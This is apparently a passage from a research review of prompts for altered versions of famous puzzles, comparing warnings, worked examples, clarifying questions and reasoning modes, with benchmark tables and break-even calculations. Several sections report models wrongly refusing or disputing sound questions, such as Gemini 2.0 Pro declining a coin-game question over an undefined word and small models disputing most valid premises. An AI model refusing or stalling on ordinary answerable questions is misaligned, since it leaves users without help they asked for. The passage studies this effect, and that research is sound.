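Willison (2025) quotes the "new variant" wording from the system prompt of Claude, Anthropic's commercial assistant. A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation. An O'Reilly article lists the wording among fixes for "gotcha" questions and explains that a model matches a slightly changed puzzle to the common version and misses the change. Besides warning of a possible change, the instruction requires Claude to copy each premise word for word before solving the puzzle.

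Breunig (2025) reports that Claude 4's system prompt dropped all of these short fixes, and infers that Anthropic had replaced them with training. The evidence is that Claude 4 correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry", which doesn't test altered puzzles. There seem to be no published figures on how well the puzzle instruction worked. The instruction was also one line in a very long prompt (Breunig puts Claude 4's version at about 23,000 tokens), and an instruction can lose its effect in a long prompt, as STAR did in the interview-coaching product.

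According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to this text apply to the company's website and mobile apps but not to its API, which other programs use to access the model. Researchers who tested Claude through the API would therefore have done so without the warning.

The most direct warning would say that someone has changed a familiar puzzle. Tests of such a warning are hard to find, even from 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but its prompt called every item a "word problem" and gave no advice about how to read it. Its results are therefore a recent baseline without a warning. Jang and colleagues came closest to a direct warning with a prompt that ruled out the Tower of Hanoi by name, but the model treated that exclusion as a typo.

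### The Forced Correct notice

Yan and colleagues call their guarantee the "Forced Correct" prompt. They placed it before both the original and the altered problems, so it did not reveal which ones they had changed. They tested 25 model configurations on the text problems, with five attempts at each problem.

The notice reduced the average shortfall on the altered problems by about 10%, from 51.96 to 46.90 points. Both this average and the table use each model's untreated score on the original problems as the ceiling.

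| Model | Altered, no notice | Altered, with notice | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 29.87 | 41.01 | 20% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 26.59 | 37.22 | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.83 | 35.44 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.66 | 26.33 | 6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 22.53 | 23.67 | 2% |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 19.36 | 17.34 | −3% |

Scores rose in 23 of the 25 configurations, so the notice seems to help a little. The gains for individual models are less certain. When Yan and colleagues repeated the test with greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1 gained 8 points instead of 4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode gained 15 instead of 4. Hunyuan Turbo-S lost about 2 points both times.

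Yan and colleagues also counted how many problems each model solved at least once in five attempts. The notice raised o1's share from 43% to 57%, so it did more than make o1 consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. Even with the notice, o1 failed 43% of the altered problems in all five attempts, although most were at elementary school level.

Results on the image problems varied more. GPT-4.5 Preview rose from 17.89 to 40.70 on the altered versions, while Amazon's Nova Pro fell from 51.58 to 36.14. Across 17 configurations, the average shortfall shrank only from 35.21 to 31.50 points, and five configurations did worse. Some of these questions, such as the one about the shaded diamonds, ask the model to confirm or deny a statement. A model could score higher on the altered versions of these just by denying more often, and GPT-4.5's score on the original images did fall by 14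 points.

### Examples with solutions

People also fall for brain-teasers when they expect an ordinary question. Yan and colleagues therefore tested whether solved examples would prepare a model for an altered problem. Besides the prompt with the original problem and its solution, they tried prompts with one or five solved altered problems, chosen at random from the rest of the collection.

The table gives the average gain, in points, on the altered text problems. The first results column covers the nine models that Yan and colleagues highlight, and the second covers all 25 configurations.

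| Added to the prompt | Nine models | All 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Original problem | 5.16 | 2.72 |
| Original problem and notice | 12.52 | 7.82 |
| One other altered problem | 3.82 | 1.49 |
| Five other altered problems | 10.33 | 5.99 |

The gains for the nine models overstate how well the examples usually work. Small models such as Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing from examples alone. The averages for all 25 models are slightly uncertain, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode and DeepSeek-V3 have identical scores in all four example conditions, which looks like a copying error.

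Combining the notice with the original problem raised scores by about the sum of their separate gains. If both were only general reminders to be careful, adding the second would probably have helped less. The combination worked best for o1, whose score rose from 29.87 to 49.37. This closed 35% of the gap to its score on the original problems, leaving it 37 points short.

Yan and colleagues print one of these prompts in full. In the original problem, four people must swim across a river within 17 minutes. They share one swimming ring that holds two people, and someone has to bring it back for the others. In the altered version, three of the four can swim without it, so the two slowest can share the ring while the others swim, and everyone gets across in 10 minutes. When Yan and colleagues gave o1 the English translation with the original as an example, its answer still had people carry the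 ring back.

This item may be unfair to o1. The altered question still asks how everyone can cross within 17 minutes, and the old plan takes exactly 17. That plan is more complicated than necessary, but it doesn't seem to break any of the altered conditions. The example also put the plan in the prompt, where the model could copy it.

Examples based on other altered problems show that the usual method may fail, but they don't contain the old answer to the current question. For GPT-4o, one example lowered the score from 21.26 to 18.73, while five raised it to 31.27.

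Some of the gain from five examples may come from the model simply learning that "no solution" is an acceptable answer. Of the 158 altered text problems, 32 have no solution, so five random examples include at least one such problem about two thirds of the time. Yan and colleagues report the effect of examples only on altered problems, so their results don't show whether the same examples would make a model look for tricks in ordinary questions.

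### Problems with no solution

Yan and colleagues also tested the unsolvable problems separately. One asks the solver to use an inaccurate balance to find a ball of a different weight. Another asks which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows on a windy day. The worked example in this test was another unsolvable problem. Without help, none of the models scored above 15%.

| Model | No addition | Notice | One example | Both |
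|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 13.13 | 30.63 | 25.63 | 58.13 |
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 16.25 | 11.25 | 46.88 |
| OpenAI o1 | 13.75 | 26.88 | 30.00 | 41.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.13 | 8.75 | 9.38 | 11.25 |

For the nine highlighted models, the notice added an average of 10.76 points, the example added 13.57, and both together added 27.32. Using both raised the average score from about 9% to 36%, closing 30% of the gap to 100%. Across all 25 configurations, using both added 17.53 points.

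GPT-4o gained far more from the notice and the unsolvable example together than from the two separately, which may be due to the notice's wording. A guarantee that a problem is correct could suggest that it has a solution, which is false here. The unsolvable example removes that suggestion by showing that a "correct" problem can have no answer.

These gains are weak evidence that the models recognized why each problem was unsolvable. The example has the same answer as every question in the test, so a model that copied that answer would score 100%. GPT-4.5 still failed 42% of the time, so it didn't always copy the answer. But the test didn't include solvable problems after the same example, so we can't tell whether the models got better at recognizing unsolvable problems or just became more willing to answer "no solution".

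For the nine models, the notice added about 11 points on the unsolvable problems and about 7 on the other 126, so its overall effect did not depend mainly on the unsolvable ones.

### Prohibitions and a checking procedure

*PHANTOM RECALL* tested a longer prompt with a list of strict rules. They prohibit unstated assumptions, "external knowledge or memorized solutions", and "assuming 'standard' interpretations unless explicitly stated". If information is missing or ambiguous, the model may reply "Cannot solve: missing [X]" instead of guessing.

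The ban on standard interpretations suits the ants puzzle. One model explained its wrong answer by writing that it was interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction", which replaces the stated condition with the familiar one.

The new prompt improved accuracy in all five open models. Recovery here uses a ceiling of 100.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with prohibitions | Gain | Recovery |
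|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM | 26.8 | 36.9 | 10.1 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7 | 56.4 | 6.7 | 13% |
| Phi 4 | 32.2 | 38.3 | 6.1 | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 27.5 | 5.4 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9 | 35.6 | 4.7 | 7% |

On 149 puzzles, these gains amount to 7 to 15 more correct answers per model. *PHANTOM RECALL* also mentions a gain of about 10% for closed models but doesn't break it down by model.

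The improvement can't be attributed to the prohibitions alone, because the same prompt also instructs the model to read the problem twice, identify the question, list the given information, solve the problem step by step and check the answer against the original wording. The prompt therefore combines a warning with forms of rereading and restating. *PHANTOM RECALL* reports that the procedure and the prohibitions worked better together than either did alone, but gives no separate scores.

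The researchers refined the prompt by testing it on benchmark problems and adding rules for the failures they observed. If those problems included the 149 puzzles, the gains on new puzzles could be smaller.

A strict ban on outside knowledge could prevent a correct answer. In one altered riddle, a condemned man has to choose between a room with raging fires in a fireplace, a room of trained shooters with loaded guns and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude models chose the third room, claiming that the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. The human answer is the first room, because the fire is in a fireplace. To reach it, a solver has to know that lions can survive three days without food and that a fireplace keeps a fire contained, neither of which the riddle states.

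### Letting the model ask questions first

A model can also ask for the information it needs. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024) tested this with seven models from that year and 30 questions that most adults find easy, including some altered puzzles. In its version of the Monty Hall problem, the host offers a switch without first opening a door, so the usual argument for switching no longer applies. Claude 3 Opus identified it as the Monty Hall problem and recommended switching anyway.

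In a follow-up experiment, each model first asked clarifying questions about the problem. After receiving relevant answers, it answered the original question. The average score rose from 28% to 39%, which closed about a fifth of the gap to the 86% that 14 people averaged on the same questions. Llama 3 70B improved from 27% to 47%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro only from 30% to 32%. Williams and Huckle count 71 answers that improved, 128 that stayed the same and 16 that got worse. (These add up to 215, although seven models and 30 questions give 210 answers.)

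This kind of help can supply the fact that decides the puzzle, as when a model asks whether the host opens a door and is told "no". The averages also include questions about counting and geography, so they don't show how much results on the altered puzzles improved. Some answers might have improved only because the model had a second attempt. A fairer comparison would give it a second attempt without new information.

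Clarifying questions have an advantage over the other prompts, because an ordinary user might be able to answer one without knowing the famous puzzle. But the model has to ask the right question. *QuestBench* (2025) tests this by having models choose among several clarifying questions for problems with missing information. The models did very well on simple mathematics but struggled to exceed 50% accuracy on logic and planning problems. Neither a chain of thought nor worked examples brought large gains across all the models. An altered puzzle could be harder still, because it often looks complete, and a model about to recite a known solution may not ask anything.

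### What a gain proves

The Forced Correct notice recovered only a tenth of the gap, which counts against typos as the main explanation but doesn't measure how often models mistake a change for a typo. The share of the gap caused by such mistakes could be higher than a tenth if the models ignored the notice's guarantee. It could be lower if the instruction to follow the literal meaning helped in another way, such as making the models check the conditions more carefully. A better test would search the models' written reasoning for remarks about typos. If the notice removed those remarks but the wrong answers remained, the remarks probably didn't cause them.

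These explanations are hard to separate. In Yan and colleagues' trials of the boat problem, o1 missed the change when the wording included only "drifting" or only "floating", but recognized it when the wording included both. The second word makes a typo less plausible, but it also gives the unusual condition more weight in the prompt.

Whether a model would have used the changed condition *without* help is a separate matter, and a gain from a warning cannot show that it would. Let *n* be the share of altered problems on which the model uses the change unaided, and *s* its accuracy when it does. If it always fails otherwise, its unaided accuracy is *n* × *s*. A perfect warning would make it use the change every time and raise its accuracy to *s*. A real warning may fall short of that, so:

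n ≤ unaided accuracy / accuracy with the warning

Adding the original problem and the notice raised o1's accuracy from 29.87% to 49.37%. Based on the ratio of these accuracies, o1 used the change unaided on an estimated 60% of the altered problems at most. This estimate assumes that the added text doesn't make the problem itself easier to solve. A larger gain from a warning lowers this limit and is therefore evidence of a weaker unaided model.

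A leading enough hint can correct nearly all wrong answers. In the car wash experiment, Jo followed each wrong answer with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then changed its answer in 19 of 20 trials. A user who could ask this question would already know the answer, and Jo acknowledges that it is leading and that "Are you sure?" would better test whether the model can correct itself.

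The final answer also does not reliably show whether the model used the decisive condition. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* checked this for the same question, using automatic pattern matching. With one version of the coaching product's prompt, 7 of 20 replies mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash and 6 recommended driving, but only 2 did both. Some replies stated the requirement without acting on it, and others reached the right answer without stating it. A test of warnings should therefore score both whether the reply states the requirement and whether its final answer is right.

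People can often answer altered riddles correctly without a warning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, 100 adults answered them with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for the models. However, the adults solved only 50.5% of the original riddles, and the researchers excluded eight responses because the participant already knew the riddle. The adults therefore had less of a habit of giving the original answers, and someone who knows the riddles by heart might benefit from a warning too.

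Hints still help recent models, at least when they contain part of the solution. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) removed the askers' hints from 40 puzzles posted online, and accuracy fell by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. Almost all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints, where accuracy fell by 23.5 and 26.3 points respectively. These hints concern the solution, not an altered condition, so the results don't show how well a warning would work on the same models.

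*Puzzling-Bench* also includes a control that would be useful in tests of warnings. It reran 215 puzzles that never had hints, using identical prompts. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right. Without such a control, a researcher could mistake random changes like these for puzzles that a warning had fixed.

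## What literal-reading prompts cost on ordinary questions

A warning that helps a model answer some altered questions correctly can also make it get ordinary ones wrong, and ordinary questions are probably much more common. Yan and colleagues measured this effect by also putting their Forced Correct notice before the unaltered problems in RoR-Bench.

### Unaltered problems with the Forced Correct notice

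Across 25 model configurations, the notice lowered scores on the original text problems by an average of 3.24 points. About half of that drop comes from one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro.

| Model | Originals, no notice | Originals, with notice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 85.95 | 87.09 | +1.14 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.08 | 86.21 | +0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.46 | 86.08 | −0.38 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.89 | 78.99 | −1.90 |
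| GPT-4o | 72.91 | 68.48 | −4.43 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 62.41 | 55.70 | −6.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.67 | 61.77 | −11.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.90 | 44.43 | −37.47 |

Six configurations scored slightly higher with the notice, and the median configuration lost less than a point. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score also fell from 78.48 to 41.14 with greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause its collapse. The average change on the image problems was zero because large gains and losses cancelled out. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 11 points on the original images, while SenseChat-Vision gained 16.

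Yan and colleagues found that models with the notice often became too strict about wording. Their printed example is the coin game, where Gemini 2.0 Pro would not answer because the problem had not defined "fair". Each player shows one side of a coin. The stranger pays 3 yuan for two heads and 1 yuan for two tails, and the user pays 2 yuan if the sides differ. Most readers would take "fair" to mean that neither player can expect to win in the long run, and the question then has an answer. If the user shows heads with probability p and the stranger does so with probability q, the user's average winnings per round are:

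3pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − 2[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] = 8pq − 3p − 3q + 1

If the stranger shows heads three eighths of the time, this comes to −1/8 whatever the user does, so the game is unfair. Ordinary questions often leave the reader to supply a definition like this, and a model told to follow the literal meaning may refuse to do so. Yan and colleagues don't count how many of Gemini's lost points came from such refusals.

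### Sound questions treated as faulty

Other researchers have tested prompts that let a model call a problem unsolvable or dispute its premise. These prompts carry the same risk for ordinary questions, even though they don't require a literal reading.

In mathematics, the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions can be small. In *ReliableMath*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) turned 313 solvable problems into 1,102 unsolvable ones by removing a condition or adding a contradictory one. They compared a standard prompt with one that also allowed the model to call a problem unsolvable or decline to answer. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes.

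| Model | Solvable problems | Unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 66.44 → 71.58 | 0.08 → 29.31 |
| GPT-4o | 46.01 → 46.01 | 0.10 → 33.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.76 → 73.49 | 0.00 → 54.89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.08 → 62.93 | 0.00 → 46.45 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.02 → 57.52 | 0.00 → 0.26 |

The permission made the smallest model in the table worse on ordinary questions and brought almost no benefit. The size of this harm may also depend on the language. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, translated the same problems into French and Greek and gave six open models a similar permission. The Gemma and Qwen models wrongly called solvable problems unsolvable more often in French and Greek than in English. Two Llama models adapted to French or Greek made this mistake most often in the language they were adapted to.

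Yang and Wang (2026) tested much newer models in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems in which one changed value or assumption makes the second version physically impossible. The models had to end every reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". In a later run, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, without telling the models to check for defects.

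| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Valid problems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 | 0 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 | 1 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 | 0 → 2 |

Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer valid problems even though it rejected none of them, so counting only false alarms would not have revealed the drop. With only 30 problems, a difference of four could partly be chance.

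The worst results come from research on questions with false premises. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested models on 240 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which contained a false assumption. An added instruction told the models to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Llama-3.1-8B never openly disputed a premise without this instruction, but with it disputed 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions. One reply included the false claim that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B disputed the sound questions slightly more often than the false premises (78% against 76%). Wagner concludes that the instruction made the models more likely to object but no better at telling which premises were false.

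These are small models, but *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for Gemini 3 Flash as well as smaller models. On four sets of questions, the methods that caught more false assumptions usually did worse on questions that had none.

### Extra questions, longer answers and typos

Models rarely ask clarifying questions by default. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that most models almost never ask them when a question is unambiguous and comes with context, and ask only slightly more often when a question is ambiguous.

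Telling a model to ask about ambiguous requests can make it ask too many questions. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 with a simulated user who had one particular meaning in mind. On ambiguous factual questions, telling the model to ask whenever a request was ambiguous cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the model also asked more questions that it had already asked or the user had already answered, up from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation. The average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and accuracy fell from 63.47% to 59.80%. The instruction did less harm when users asked for charts, where conversations grew only from 1.83 to 2.30 turns and accuracy hardly changed. Every request in the test was ambiguous, so we don't know how often the instruction would make GPT-5.4 question a clear one.

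Longer answers seem to be a smaller problem, at least in mathematics. When Xue and colleagues allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, DeepSeek-R1's average response fell from about 4,090 to 3,820 tokens on solvable problems and from about 6,510 to 4,380 on unsolvable ones. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gives examples of reasoning models writing at great length when a question lacks a premise, and allowing them to answer "unsolvable" may prevent some of this.

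No published test seems to measure how a literal-reading prompt affects answers to questions with real typos. RoR-Bench can't measure this because it treats any departure from the familiar version of a problem as deliberate and counts the literal answer as correct. A proper test would add accidental slips to ordinary problems and count the answer to the intended question as correct. The Forced Correct notice could do badly on such a test, since its guarantee that the problem contains no mistakes would be false.

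### The break-even share

A prompt that helps on altered questions and hurts on ordinary ones is worth using only if enough of the questions are altered. Let a be the share of altered questions, g the points a method gains on them and l the points it loses on ordinary ones. The average score then changes by:

a × g − (1 − a) × l

This is positive only when:

a > l / (g + l)

The right-hand side is the break-even share. The table gives this share for the Forced Correct notice on RoR-Bench's text problems and for CAD on FLAN-T5 11B, using Shi and colleagues' scores on swapped and unaltered Natural Questions.

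| Method and model | Gain on altered items (g) | Loss on ordinary items (l) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.67 | 0.38 | 9% |
| Notice, GPT-4.5 Preview | 10.63 | 1.90 | 15% |
| Notice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.61 | 4.93 | 36% |
| Notice, average of all configurations | 5.06 | 3.24 | 39% |
| CAD, FLAN-T5 11B | 4.1 | 3.0 | 42% |
| Notice, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.08 | 11.90 | 66% |
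| Notice, Gemini 2.0 Pro | 11.00 | 37.47 | 77% |

Gemini 2.0 Pro gained slightly more on the altered problems than GPT-4.5 did, but the share of altered questions must be five times as high for its gains to offset its losses. There is no such threshold for o1, because its scores rose on both altered and unaltered questions. The same is true of CAD on the six models that improved on both.

GPT-4.5's low break-even share of 15% is uncertain. With greedy decoding, the model gained 9.50 points and lost 6.32, which raises it to 40%. A developer would need many more than 158 pairs of problems to estimate the break-even share well.

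Nobody seems to know what share of real questions are altered. The nearest figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They found a false assumption in about 13%, though with so small a sample the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%. When scores were weighted by the 13% figure, plain answering did better than any method for catching false assumptions. Wang and colleagues say the share may be higher in medicine or law, where users often lack the relevant knowledge.

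Altered versions of famous puzzles must be rarer than false assumptions. Even if they made up 13% of questions, the notice would lower GPT-4.5's average score by 0.3 points and the average model's by 2.2. If they made up 1%, GPT-4.5 would lose 1.8 points. These estimates apply a loss measured on brain-teasers to every kind of question, which probably overstates the loss, since a request to summarize an email, for example, gives a model less to quibble over.

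The formula also assumes that every error costs the same. If an error on an ordinary question costs c times as much as one on an altered question, the break-even share becomes:

c × l / (g + c × l)

With the notice's average gain and loss, the threshold is 24% when c is one half and 56% when c is 2. A low c makes sense if the typical failure on an ordinary question is a needless query and the typical failure on a faulty one is a confident wrong answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. A dose based on an invented weight could harm the dog, while asking for a weight the user has already given only wastes a few seconds. A tutoring company whose pupils give up when the model raises needless queries might set c above 1.

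Typos also raise the break-even share. Suppose a share t of the questions that differ from a familiar version do so by accident, and the method moves the model to the literal reading equally often whether the change is accidental or deliberate. The method then gains g points on the deliberate changes and loses g on the accidental ones, for a net gain of g(1 − 2t). If a quarter of the differences are accidental, the notice's average gain halves to 2.53 points and its break-even share rises from 39% to 56%. If more than half are accidental, the method loses points on average even on the questions that differ.

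### Warning only when a question looks suspicious

A developer could use a detector to decide which questions get the warning. If the detector flags a share h of altered questions and a share f of ordinary ones, and the warning works equally well on flagged and unflagged questions, the break-even share becomes:

f × l / (h × g + f × l)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of h to f. A detector that flags questions at random has h equal to f, so it does less harm and less good but does not change the threshold.

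Wagner tested this on the Reddit questions. The detector was a simple classifier that took the model's internal vectors as input and was trained on none of the test questions. It added the instruction to dispute false assumptions to about 35% of questions, and Wagner compared this with adding it to the same share of questions at random. The last column below counts each disputed false premise as a gain and each disputed sound question as a loss.

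| Model | When the instruction appears | False premises disputed | Sound questions disputed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Always | 74% | 57% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 26% | 20% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Detector | 42% | 14% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Always | 76% | 78% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 27% | 27% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Detector | 41% | 16% | 28.1% |

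The detector helps, but both thresholds are well above the 13% that Wang and colleagues found in WildChat. The true thresholds are probably higher, because a model can dispute a false premise without correcting it. When the instruction was always present, an automatic check confirmed a correct objection from Llama for only 47% of the false premises. Counting only those objections would raise that row's threshold from 43.5% to about 55%, although Wagner notes that the check missed some valid paraphrases.

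Using the model itself as the detector requires no internal vectors, but its errors can cancel most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues gave models the assumptions behind each question and asked whether those assumptions were true. With no documents to consult, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false assumptions in questions about cancer, but also 67% of the true ones. With web search, on questions built from Wikidata, it rejected 94% of the false assumptions and 24% of the true ones. A detector with the first pair of rates would lower the notice's average break-even share from 39% to 32%, and one with the second pair would lower it to 14%. These estimates are only illustrative, because spotting a false fact is a different task from spotting an altered puzzle.

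If altered questions are very rare, even a good detector isn't enough to make the notice help overall. If they make up 1% of questions, and the notice has its average gain and loss, the detector would have to flag altered questions at about 63 times the rate it flags ordinary ones.

A detector for altered puzzles could add the warning only when a question resembles a well-known puzzle. Requests for email summaries would then not get the warning, but the original puzzles still would. The detector's usefulness therefore depends on the share of altered puzzles among the questions it flags. If people ask the original nine times for every altered version, that share is 10%, still below GPT-4.5's threshold of 15%. The detector could skip exact copies of the original, but people retell famous puzzles in their own words, so different wording doesn't show that a condition has changed. There seems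 to be no published test of such a detector.

### Answering both readings, or stating one

A model can also answer both readings of a question. For the altered car problem, it could reply that the cars never meet if they drive apart, but would meet after about 2 hours 18 minutes if the user meant that they drive toward each other. This serves both the user who made a typo and the user who meant the change, but it makes the answer a sentence longer. Doing this for every question would be tiresome, and the model would still need to detect the unusual condition.

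Tests of this remedy on altered puzzles are hard to find, but some model replies from Yang and Wang's study provide related evidence. In their first run, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of the 12, the model named the flaw and then solved a corrected problem. One problem described a beam on a bed that can push but not pull. A gauge reading showed that the left end had moved down, but the other data implied that it lifts. Fable 5.1 pointed out the conflict, set the reading aside and solved for a lifted end.

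An engineer who reads that reply knows what the model did. A program that checks only the status would get "solved", and in five of the 11 replies the correction appeared only in the prose. A developer who wants the model to disclose how it read the question therefore needs a place for that in the output format. Disclosure also depends on a correct diagnosis. On the same beam problem, Claude Sonnet 5 took the false gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

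Stating a single reading is shorter, and it would have been enough for the coin game. Gemini 2.0 Pro could have written that it took "fair" to mean that neither player wins on average, then answered. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) points out that accepting an asker's stated premise is cooperative in ordinary conversation, and that an answer that depends on it is a legitimate conditional answer. Accepting a premise is riskier when it comes from a retrieved document, a tool or another AI agent, because these sources shouldn't determine what the question assumes. A developer could have the model accept a user's premise with a short note and check premises from other sources more strictly.

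Dutta and colleagues tested a prompt meant to balance making assumptions with asking questions. They used an automated review of 600 conversations to find recurring mistakes, then added instructions about when to ask and how precise the questions should be. On the ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4 completed 39.49% of conversations without a wrong assumption or a repeated or irrelevant question, compared with 31.84% with no guidance and 24.61% when told to ask about any ambiguity. Accuracy was about the same as with no guidance. The 600 conversations came from the same three collections as the test questions, so the prompt may work less well on other data. Its effect on clear requests has not been measured.

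## Whether step-by-step reasoning makes these methods unnecessary

A reasoning model can use its long chain of thought to spot a changed condition, or to take back a recited solution, without a special prompt or decoding rule. If reasoning did this reliably, the other methods would matter only for older models and for systems that have to answer immediately. Reasoning models score much higher than earlier models on some altered puzzles, but the advantage often disappears when researchers compare the same model with and without reasoning.

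### Reasoning models against older models

The reasoning model o3 solved far more altered puzzles than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. It solved 74.2% on Unpuzzles, against 19.6% for GPT-4o, and 59.73% in *PHANTOM RECALL*, against 29.53%. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 of the 105 variants that GPT-4o got wrong and failed only 3 of the 44 that GPT-4o got right.

Reasoning models also reuse less of the solutions to the original puzzles. Malek and colleagues found steps or assumptions left over from those solutions in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to altered puzzles and in 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, compared with 76 of GPT-4o's.

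*Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a public collection of altered riddles and thought experiments, supports the same conclusion. Its maintainer credits much of the models' progress to the internal reasoning introduced with o1, which lets a model correct an earlier mistake. One item shows how this could work. In the original puzzle, four people need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross a bridge. They share one torch and cross at most two at a time, and they can all get across in 17 minutes. The altered version changes the 2 to a 3 but keeps the 17-minute limit. A model that starts to recite the usual plan can still add up the new times (3 + 1 + 10 + 3 + 3 = 20) and see that the plan no longer fits, which it couldn't do if it had to answer at once.

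But o3 is also newer than GPT-4o and differs from it in other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning. *PHANTOM RECALL* labels the two sets of results "Thinking" and "Non-Thinking", but for Gemini these are also different models, 2.5 Pro and the smaller 2.5 Flash. Pro solved 33 variants that Flash missed, while Flash solved 18 that Pro missed.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

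Yan and colleagues ran two models on RoR-Bench both with and without reasoning. They also tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Each cell of the table gives the figure without reasoning first, then the figure with it. The last two columns show the effect, in points, of adding the Forced Correct notice.

| Model | Originals | Altered | Notice: gain on altered | Notice: loss on originals |
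|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.34 → 80.02 | 26.83 → 25.06 | 8.61 → 4.18 | 4.93 → 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.67 → 81.90 | 21.39 → 23.80 | 6.08 → 3.42 | 11.90 → 2.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 71.90 → 86.46 | 18.73 → 22.66 | 8.61 → 3.67 | 0.51 → 0.38 |

Reasoning helped more on the original problems than on the altered ones, so the gap between them widened in all three cases. On the altered image problems, Gemini gained 3.5 points and Claude less than half a point.

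With reasoning on, the notice helped about half as much, but it also lowered scores on the original problems less. Reasoning without the notice had barely raised scores on the altered problems, so the notice's smaller benefit doesn't mean that reasoning had already fixed the same errors. The halving is also uncertain, since Claude's thinking mode gained 15 points from the notice under greedy decoding.

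Unpuzzles allows one similar comparison, between Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version. On the 64 puzzles that Malek and colleagues also moved into new settings, the two versions scored about the same on the originals (67% and 66%), but the Thinking version did worse on the altered puzzles (36% against 53%). It also did worse when the same easy logic appeared in an unfamiliar setting (48% against 70%), so it may have had trouble with easy questions in general rather than a stronger tendency to give the famous solutions.

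### ReasoningTrap

Jang and colleagues make the most detailed case against reasoning, using a test they built called ReasoningTrap. Its 164 items are 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles based on ten familiar ideas. In one puzzle, an attendant has to make room for a car in a garage with infinitely many spaces. In the familiar version, a hotel is full and the guests have to be rearranged, but this garage is only partly full, so the driver can take any empty space.

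For the mathematics problems, a small OpenAI model wrote five variants of each of 90 problems from AIME, an American school competition, and 130 of the hardest problems in the MATH500 collection. A second model and a human reviewer removed variants that were invalid, unsolvable or too close to the original. Of the 1,100 variants, 34 from AIME and 50 from MATH500 remained.

Besides ordinary accuracy, Jang and colleagues report a score that leaves out misread problems. It counts only attempts whose opening paragraphs reflect the altered condition:

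score when understood = correct attempts that reflect the condition / all attempts that reflect the condition

If 60 of 100 attempts reflect the condition and 30 of those 60 are correct, the score is 50%, regardless of the other 40. The table gives both scores as percentages, without and with reasoning. The first and fourth rows compare a model with a separate reasoning model, and the other rows compare two modes of one model.

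| Model | Puzzles, all attempts | Puzzles, when understood | AIME, all attempts | AIME, when understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
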